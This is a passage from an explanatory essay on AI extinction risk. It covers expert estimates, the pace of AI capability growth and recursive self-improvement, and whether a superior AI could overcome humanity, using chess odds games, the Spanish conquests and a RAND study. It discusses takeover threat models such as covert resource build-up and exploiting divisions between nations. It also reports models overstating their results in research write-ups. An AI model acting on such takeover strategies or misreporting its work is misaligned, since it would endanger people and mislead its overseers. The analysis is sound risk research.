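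A general strike can force a government to give way while the country depends on its workers, but it would achieve little once AI did their jobs. Resistance would therefore have to start while AI was still replacing people, when many of them might be enjoying cheaper goods and better services.

The slow adoption that Kapoor and colleagues expect would give people more time to organise, but it would not rule out gradual disempowerment, which happens through adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. Those jobs will last only if organisations that keep humans in control can compete with those that don't, or if governments require all organisations to keep humans in control.

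## What experts estimate and what divides them

Researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction range from under half a per cent to more than 90 per cent. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some comes from people estimating different things.

Experts' risk estimates became widely known in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that his post drew over 110 million views and that many readers learned for the first time that AI researchers routinely discuss their "p(doom)". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, defines the term loosely as the probability that AI causes human extinction "or similarly disastrous outcomes", so two people with the same p(doom) may disagree about whether anyone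 would survive.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon's warning. According to Common Dreams, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, though he called present models low risk. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high". Both figures are minimums, so the researchers' actual estimates may be higher.

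MIRI puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments adopt aggressive policies. Someone who accepts 90 per cent but thinks governments have a four in five chance of adopting such policies, and that the policies would remove the danger, would have an overall estimate of 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, which is compatible with Hubinger's. Greenblatt's 25 per cent instead assumes that misaligned AI has already taken over.

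### What the surveys measured

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds in late 2025, and could revise their ratings between rounds after reading one another's reasons. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations took no new measures against it. The highest average was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development and spreading copies of itself.

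Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* described the 21.5 per cent figure as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". But the study's definition of catastrophe includes more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and 100 billion dollars is roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. The figure is therefore nearly useless as an estimate of extinction risk, and comparing it with Hubinger's would be a mistake. It is also a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up. It may still matter for policy, because MIT Sloan describes the catastrophic risks in the study as far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk.

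In May and June 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of short-range forecasts) considered much larger disasters for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The experts thought an AI catastrophe that killed at least 10 per cent of the world's population was about five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. This is some of the most direct evidence that experts consider a fast-growing capability gap more dangerous, although a catastrophe at that threshold would fall far short of extinction, leaving more than seven billion people alive. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but some doubted that a disaster would kill that many people, because smaller ones might first prompt governments to act.

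Other surveys have covered what researchers want or what worries them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on an autumn 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In an earlier survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), 29 per cent favoured developing AI as quickly as possible and about four in ten did not. The questions differed, so the results don't prove that opinion has shifted. People may also want a slower pace for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as jobs or misinformation.

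When a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?", existential threat was not the main answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. An open question avoids suggesting an answer, but this one only reveals people's biggest worry. Someone who named misinformation might still give extinction a 5 per cent chance.

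In a well-known 2023 survey by AI Impacts, Grace's research group, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5 per cent. The 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI venues. The question included futures in which everybody survives but humans never regain control, so many respondents would presumably have given a lower figure for extinction alone.

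Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey, but he declined because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* explains that respondents had to assume for some questions that somebody will eventually build AI that outperforms humans at every task. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to the complaint that only a handful of people answered the questions about extinction. At least 95 per cent of respondents answered each of the two types of question that mentioned extinction, and AI Impacts assigned the exact wordings at random. But random assignment doesn't show how the six in seven invitees who never replied would have answered.

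The wording of the question clearly affected the answers. One group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because humans were unable to control AI. Their median was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question, even though their question covered fewer ways for the outcome to come about. Many respondents probably had no settled estimate and picked a round number.

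In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants argued with one another for months before settling on their forecasts. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The tournament counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. AI has since improved faster than either group expected. The typical superforecaster thought AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical expert said 2030, but it happened in 2025. This is a reason to trust their forecasts of AI progress less, but it doesn't prove that their estimates of extinction were too low, because AI could progress quickly and still be safe.

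### Estimating an event without precedent

We can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on days with a forecast of 10 per cent. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody has a record of predicting it. Even surviving the next decade would tell us little about which of the lower estimates was right. Suppose we consider it equally likely that the true risk over the decade is 10 per cent or 1 per cent. If humanity survives, the probability that 10 per cent was right falls only from 50 per cent to:

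0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.99) ≈ 48 per cent

Survival would be much stronger evidence against a very high estimate. If the only two possible estimates were 90 per cent and 1 per cent, the probability that 90 per cent was right would fall to about 9 per cent. But MIRI expects the danger to come from superintelligence, so surviving the years before anyone builds it is weak evidence against MIRI's view.

Averaging many experts' answers reduces their individual errors but leaves any error they share. Shared error is a serious concern here because many of the estimates depend on what happens once AI starts designing better AI. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of that process. Saeri and colleagues describe their own percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies.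 We can reasonably conclude from the estimates that many well-informed people, including some who work at AI companies, take the risk of extinction seriously, but not how large that risk is.

A single number also conceals the reasoning behind it. Take the three factors from earlier: the chance that AI could take over, the chance that it tries, and the chance that everyone then dies. With invented numbers, two people could both arrive at 10 per cent:

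0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.10

0.8 × 0.125 × 1 = 0.10

The first person thinks AI would probably try to take over if it could, but that some humans would usually survive. The second thinks AI would rarely try, but that nobody would survive if it succeeded. If both came to believe that a successful takeover would kill everyone, the first person's estimate of extinction risk would rise to 40 per cent and the second's would stay the same.

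### Where the arguments part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compared people's reasoning about AI rather than their numerical estimates. It used nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and other guests. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke it into chains of reasoning. Each chain has a conclusion and supporting premises, which can be facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgements. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their work and produced the final version.

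The models also filled in premises that guests left unstated. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that guaranteeing permanent safety would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. His argument also assumes that nobody has ever done anything like this, but he didn't say so.

Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from different guests, which produced 9,182 pairs. In 82 per cent of them, the two conclusions were incompatible. The team used the models to look for the root disagreements in these pairs, meaning those that would remain even if the two guests settled everything else.

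| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often guests used it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Guests stated many facts but disagreed about relatively few of them. They disagreed much more about what will happen and what causes what. A small share of their disagreements was about definitions.

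For example, Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both consider human extinction unacceptable, but LeCun thinks the danger is overstated. He expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards along the way, while Yampolskiy expects AI to keep improving and eventually modify itself beyond anyone's control. LeCun also thinks well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy answers that humanity gets no second chance after extinction. Four of their other disagreements would disappear if they agreed on whether progress will be gradual.

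The study also counted how often guests relied on particular causal stories. "Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity" appears in 14 chains from 12 speakers. This story is close to MIRI's argument that an AI far ahead of humans would displace them in pursuit of its own goals. "Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable" appears in 6 chains from 4 speakers. In this story, a much cleverer AI can predict and exploit people, who can't control it or negotiate with it. The result is manipulation, abuse and catastrophe, but not necessarily extinction. Guests therefore combined the gap with a claim about the AI's goals more often than they relied on the gap alone.

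On the optimistic side, ten speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and eight thought the real danger was people misusing AI. Five argued that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave humans, so it would have no motive to threaten anyone. One speaker thought the capability gap lowers the risk, because an AI astronomically more capable than humans would have no reason to fight over the things humans care about. Another thought AI would still depend on human infrastructure, so if it brought down civilisation, it would die out while some people survived.

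These counts don't measure how good the arguments are, or how common they are among AI researchers. One host chose the guests, and the interviews go back to 2018, so some of the speakers had much weaker AI in mind. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the chains with summaries that language models had also written. Still, Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project reached a similar conclusion by a different method. After months of discussion, the opposing experts it brought together had barely changed their minds, and they too differed mainly over causes and forecasts.

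### What evidence would have to settle

People disagree about extinction risk mostly because of differing views on causes and forecasts rather than differing values. Learning more about AI could therefore bring them closer, provided the evidence bears on the points in dispute.

Experts disagree about how large the capability gap between humans and AI is and how fast it is growing. Speed matters because the safeguards LeCun proposes would take time to develop, and anyone who sees no path to superintelligence will find the rest of the argument hypothetical. Relevant evidence includes how AI compares with skilled people at difficult work, how much it is speeding up AI research, and forecasts of when it will surpass humans.

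People also disagree about whether a lead in capability would let an AI kill everyone. To do so and survive, an AI would have to reach even the most isolated people and run its own power stations and chip factories without human workers. The outcome also depends on how strong human defences are and whether other AIs would help people or join the attack.

Experts also disagree about an AI's motives, including whether it would try to take over and whether it would kill or spare people if it succeeded. LeCun thinks people have little reason to give AI a desire to dominate, but if instrumental convergence is right, AI could seek control anyway as a means to other goals. Experiments on current models can test some of these claims, although a model that can't take over may behave differently from one that can.

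Moderate differences on each point can add up to an enormous difference in the final estimate. With invented numbers for the same three factors:

Pessimist: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Optimist: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.025

The pessimist and the optimist differ by at most a factor of 4.5 on any single judgement, but the pessimist's final estimate is about 30 times the optimist's. If experiments persuaded the pessimist that AI would try to take over only 20 per cent of the time, that estimate would fall to about 17 per cent. It would still be nearly seven times the optimist's, because the two would still disagree about whether AI could take over and whether anyone would survive.

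## How wide the gap is now and how fast it may grow

As of December 2026, AI can do some intellectual work that no human had managed, but it still fails at work that ordinary professionals do every day, so no single number describes the gap between AI and humans. AI is also improving quickly, partly because it now does some of the research that makes AI better.

### Where AI leads

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every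 step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

AI has solved other famous problems too. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems computers can't solve efficiently, even approximately. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Grace had suggested that solving some problems depends on the single best mind, and that the first AI to solve one is therefore ahead of everyone. The Riemann hypothesis looks like such a problem, although a skilled mathematician helped choose the approach.

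AI is also catching up where it used to be weak. In spring 2026 even the best models had trouble winning at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. By October they won more than nine games in ten at its basic difficulty, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter. Epoch also had models play a board game ten times to see whether they learned from practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models were the first to improve substantially.

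### Where AI falls short

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test whether AI can do paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, though a client would still have reason to reject most of the work.

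According to a reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields. Hardly anyone could do professional work in more than a few of those fields, so Fable 5.2 is probably better than any single person across the index as a whole, though still worse than specialists on most of the projects.

Hong and colleagues tested AI on the work of their own organisation, Epoch. They gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results by the standards they expect of staff. The two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their limits so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then treated these failures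 as a key finding about the models.

In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. However, Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered. It had already removed one on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. AI can therefore keep failing every task left in the test even while it takes over more of the work.

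### What the tests leave out

All these tests measure whether AI can complete assigned work when nobody is trying to stop it, so they don't measure its power over humans. Winning a conflict could require hiding plans, gaining allies, acquiring weapons and reacting to an opponent. An AI could be excellent at these and still do poorly at some assigned tasks, such as designing clear charts.

Hacking is closer to what would matter in a conflict with AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. But this was a controlled test, and in a real conflict people could disconnect machines or hunt for the intruder.

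The tests also compare one agent's work with one professional's, so they miss most of the advantage that Karnofsky expects AI to get from running millions of copies.

### How fast scores are rising

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a mathematics index on a comparable scale. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty *b*, and the chance that the model answers correctly is:

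1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty is right half the time, and a model whose ability is one unit higher is right 73 per cent of the time. Epoch then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150.

Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend. That is 24 points higher than GPT-5 scored 15 months earlier, a rise of about 19 points a year. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch had estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

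The scale has no fixed point for human ability, so a score of 174 can't show how far AI is ahead of or behind people. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, also argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so the step from 150 to 160 might be a much bigger or smaller improvement than the step from 160 to 170. A single score also doesn't show differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

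Epoch AI found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models by trial and error. AI may therefore be improving more slowly at persuasion or military strategy than those three measures suggest.

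### AI that speeds up AI research

Good's intelligence explosion depends on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Part of this loop is already running. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

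The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main measurement at 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

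Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers' work, because progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three to double the total from two to four.

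Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of each, so tripling output with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much work. Cotra's range for the work needed is four to nine times. Because the easiest discoveries are made first, the figure rises to perhaps ten, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year.

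### What could slow the loop

Whether the acceleration compounds depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first improvement takes a month and every improvement makes research 20 per cent faster. If each improvement also needs 30 per cent more work than the last, it takes 1.3 ÷ 1.2 times as long, so progress slows down despite the help from AI. If each needs only 10 per cent more work, it takes 1.1 ÷ 1.2 times as long, and even an endless series of improvements would fit into a year:

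1 ÷ (1 − 1.1 ÷ 1.2) = 12 months

Something else would become the limit long before that. Computing power for experiments is an obvious candidate, since Bogaart and colleagues report that the new capacity added each quarter takes about nine months to double. Another is the tasks AI can't do, which take up a growing share of researchers' time as AI does the rest (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies a third, the need for data from real-world experiments. However, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

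New ideas could be a bottleneck too. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved almost none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated their results. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still couldn't match it.

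In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the research questions from two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments, even if people supply most of the ideas. In that case, the loop would depend on people until AI became better at choosing what to try. Both trials also used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and each covered only one or two research problems.

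### Forecasts of superhuman AI

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that its forecasts had barely changed. Less than three months later, the group shortened them sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), mainly because of METR's report. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

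The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates, but they are for a different milestone and assume it will be reached this century.

| Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|
| A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human AI researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |
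| AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) |

The different milestones may explain some of the disagreement, because someone could consistently expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and superhuman lawyers, managers and teachers only in 2050. They can't explain all of it, because an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would beat 90th-percentile professionals in most occupations, and Lifland and colleagues think such an AI may well arrive before 2028. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before METR's report and most of the mathematical results.

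Lifland and colleagues reach similar dates by several methods, but the methods aren't independent. Several start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either would affect every method that uses it. The group has also overestimated the speed of progress before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, a step that takes a year in the scenario would take 16 months.

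Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months. Many others remain sceptical of such short timelines.

### Time to notice and correct mistakes

The faster the gap widens, the less time people have to learn from one generation of AI before the next arrives. Suppose a company discovers that its training has given an AI the wrong goals, and needs six months to find a fix. If it trains a new generation every year, the fix can be ready for the next one. But if a new generation takes only two months, the company will train three more before it has the fix unless it stops, and the flawed AI may do much of the work of training them.

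People may also recognise a warning too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this judgement 16 weeks after 15 July. At twice the earlier pace, 16 weeks brings about as much progress as seven months used to.

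Outsiders have less evidence about the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that public models alone could be consistent with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, whereas data on Anthropic's internal models show that progress is accelerating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

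If the gap widened more slowly, people would have more chances to see small failures and fix their causes. But the stage at which an AI might need mass killing to win would also last longer, and people could use the extra time to hand over more control. If the gap widened suddenly, that stage would be shorter, but people would have to trust a model based on safety tests of much weaker ones. A sudden change could also give one side a reason to attack before the balance of power shifted.

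Checking AI's work also takes time. After the misleading write-ups in Owen and Bye's test, researchers had to check every result themselves. A company that did this for all the research its AI produced would be more likely to catch a serious error, but it would fall behind a rival that didn't.

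## Whether a more capable AI could overcome and kill everyone

However fast the capability gap grows, an AI that turned on humanity would probably start with fewer weapons, factories and allies than its opponents, and would have to make up for that with skill. Even an AI that could defeat every army might be unable to reach every remote village and Antarctic base.

### What a lead in skill is worth

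Chess provides good measurements of how superhuman skill fares against humans who start with more. Players have Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1 ÷ 1.01, or 0.99. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds in the stronger player's favour by ten. A player with a large lead is therefore almost certain to win if both players start with the same pieces.

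Leela, a chess engine far stronger than any human, also plays games in which it starts with pieces missing. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which it gave up a rook against opponents ranging from strong club players to an international master, the title below grandmaster. The humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. Leela moved at the speed of blitz, in which a whole game takes a few minutes, and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent. Under the rating formula, that is the expected score for a player rated 155 points above the opposition. The opponents' ratings averaged 2166, so Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2321. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by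 another engine, and some people lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

In blitz, grandmasters often lose to Leela even with an extra knight. Larry Kaufman reports in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that Alexei Sarana, a top player, lost 12.5 to 0.5 with that advantage. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost 14 to 2. Levy Rozman, an international master, had the much bigger advantage of an extra queen and won a five-game match by only 3 to 2.

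Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions of Leela on his own computers, later offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried and failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, lost more games than he won on his first day but eventually won 20 to 14.

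How much material Leela can give away and still win depends on how long its opponents have to think. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* estimates that a human with an extra queen needs a rating of about 2350 to break even in five-minute games, and about 2550 with one minute each plus a second a move. With one minute and no extra time, only Nakamura had scored 40 per cent or more.

Similarly, Leela without a rook had a performance rating of 2909 in blitz against some of the world's top 50 players, almost 600 points higher than in the slow games in Jerusalem. A player rated 600 points above an opponent is expected to score 97 per cent. In slow chess, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when it plays without a rook, and about 2600 when it plays without a knight. The best grandmasters are stronger than that, so they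 should still win.

People fighting an AI that thought much faster than they did would have little time to consider each decision, at least in the parts of the conflict that didn't have to wait for physical events. Anything that slowed the conflict down or gave people more warning of it would help them.

### Where the world differs from chess

Superhuman skill can make up for only so much missing material. On the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, each side starts with 39 points, so Leela without its queen still has 77 per cent of its material. This is only a rough measure of the handicap, since Kaufman thinks the scale fits the end of a game better than the start. Nobody would expect Leela to beat a grandmaster if it had only a king and two pawns. An AI with no army at all would be much further behind than Leela is without its queen.

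Unlike a chess player who starts with fewer pieces, an AI could build up its resources before attacking, as Karnofsky expects AIs to do. It could also choose when to begin, and people might not know that a conflict had started. The AI's initial disadvantage may therefore matter less than whether people notice the build-up in time to stop it.

Other differences favour humans. A chess engine sees the whole board, knows all the rules and can work out exactly what each move would do. In a war, both sides hide things, machines break down and people act unexpectedly. Humans can also disconnect computers or cut off their electricity, which the rules of chess don't allow.

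Leela's results also came partly from special preparation. The Spectator Australia notes that people tuned the version that played Nakamura for games it started without a knight. One player in a forum discussion of those matches thought that Leela preferred tricky moves to the strongest ones and avoided exchanging pieces, which works well against humans because they eventually fall for a trick. An AI planning a takeover could study history and run simulations, but it couldn't rehearse against the real world thousands of times. Humans would lack practice too. Xiong said that many earlier games against Leela had helped him win, but humanity might face only one takeover attempt, unless weaker AIs had already tried and failed.

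People would probably have AI helping them too, but researchers found in 2025 that weaker systems supervise stronger ones less reliably as the capability gap between them widens. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, suggest comparing AI's capabilities with society's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt what AI does. They argue that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since safeguards may still have some margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. The comparison is useful because it accounts for ways people can improve their position without becoming more intelligent, such as keeping AI away from weapons and power grids. But neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate how much margin is left.

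### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru also started with far fewer people than their enemies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and he defeated the Aztec empire with the help of local allies and smallpox. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought him and then joined him. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed the new emperor. When Cortés came back to besiege Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, who did most of the fighting.

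Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. He had 168, while Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. The Incas had just fought a civil war over who should be emperor. An epidemic, possibly smallpox, had probably helped cause the war by killing the previous emperor. Peoples who resented Inca rule then sided with the Spaniards.

Both conquests suggest that a small force can win without being stronger than everyone else combined, if the other side is divided and depends on a few leaders. An AI could exploit divisions between countries by offering each of them help against its rivals. But the Spaniards didn't plan the epidemics that helped them, and without disease and allies Cortés would probably have lost. The conquests are therefore weak evidence that superior planning alone can overcome such a large numerical disadvantage.

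We also remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida, and only four of them survived. An AI that copied the successful expeditions would take a considerable risk, unless it could judge its chances much better than the Spaniards did.

The conquered peoples didn't die out. Disease, war and forced labour killed most of them over the next century, but an Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572, and millions of people still speak the languages of the two empires. The Spaniards wanted workers and taxes, so they had a reason to keep people alive. An AI with its own machines might have no such reason, and the conquests don't show whether a conqueror who wanted to kill everyone could have done it.

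### The RAND study

RAND, an American research organisation that helped develop nuclear strategy during the Cold War, studied that problem in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving no survivors, and not whether it would want to.

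| Means | Main obstacle | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Too few warheads to kill everyone in so many places | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Isolated communities would escape unless the AI also reached them | Can't rule out extinction |
| Deliberately overheating the planet with powerful greenhouse gases | Someone would have to make huge quantities without others noticing | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

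The conclusion about nuclear weapons depends mostly on physical limits that intelligence alone couldn't change. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer says that even the worst use of them would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there aren't enough of them to contaminate all usable farmland. But those limits apply to today's arsenals. In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, panellist Dr Geist agreed that existing weapons probably couldn't cause extinction, but thought a country could build an arsenal that plausibly might. An AI with its own industry might be able to do the same. Other researchers worry more than RAND about existing weapons. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that treats nuclear war as an unlikely extinction threat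 this century.

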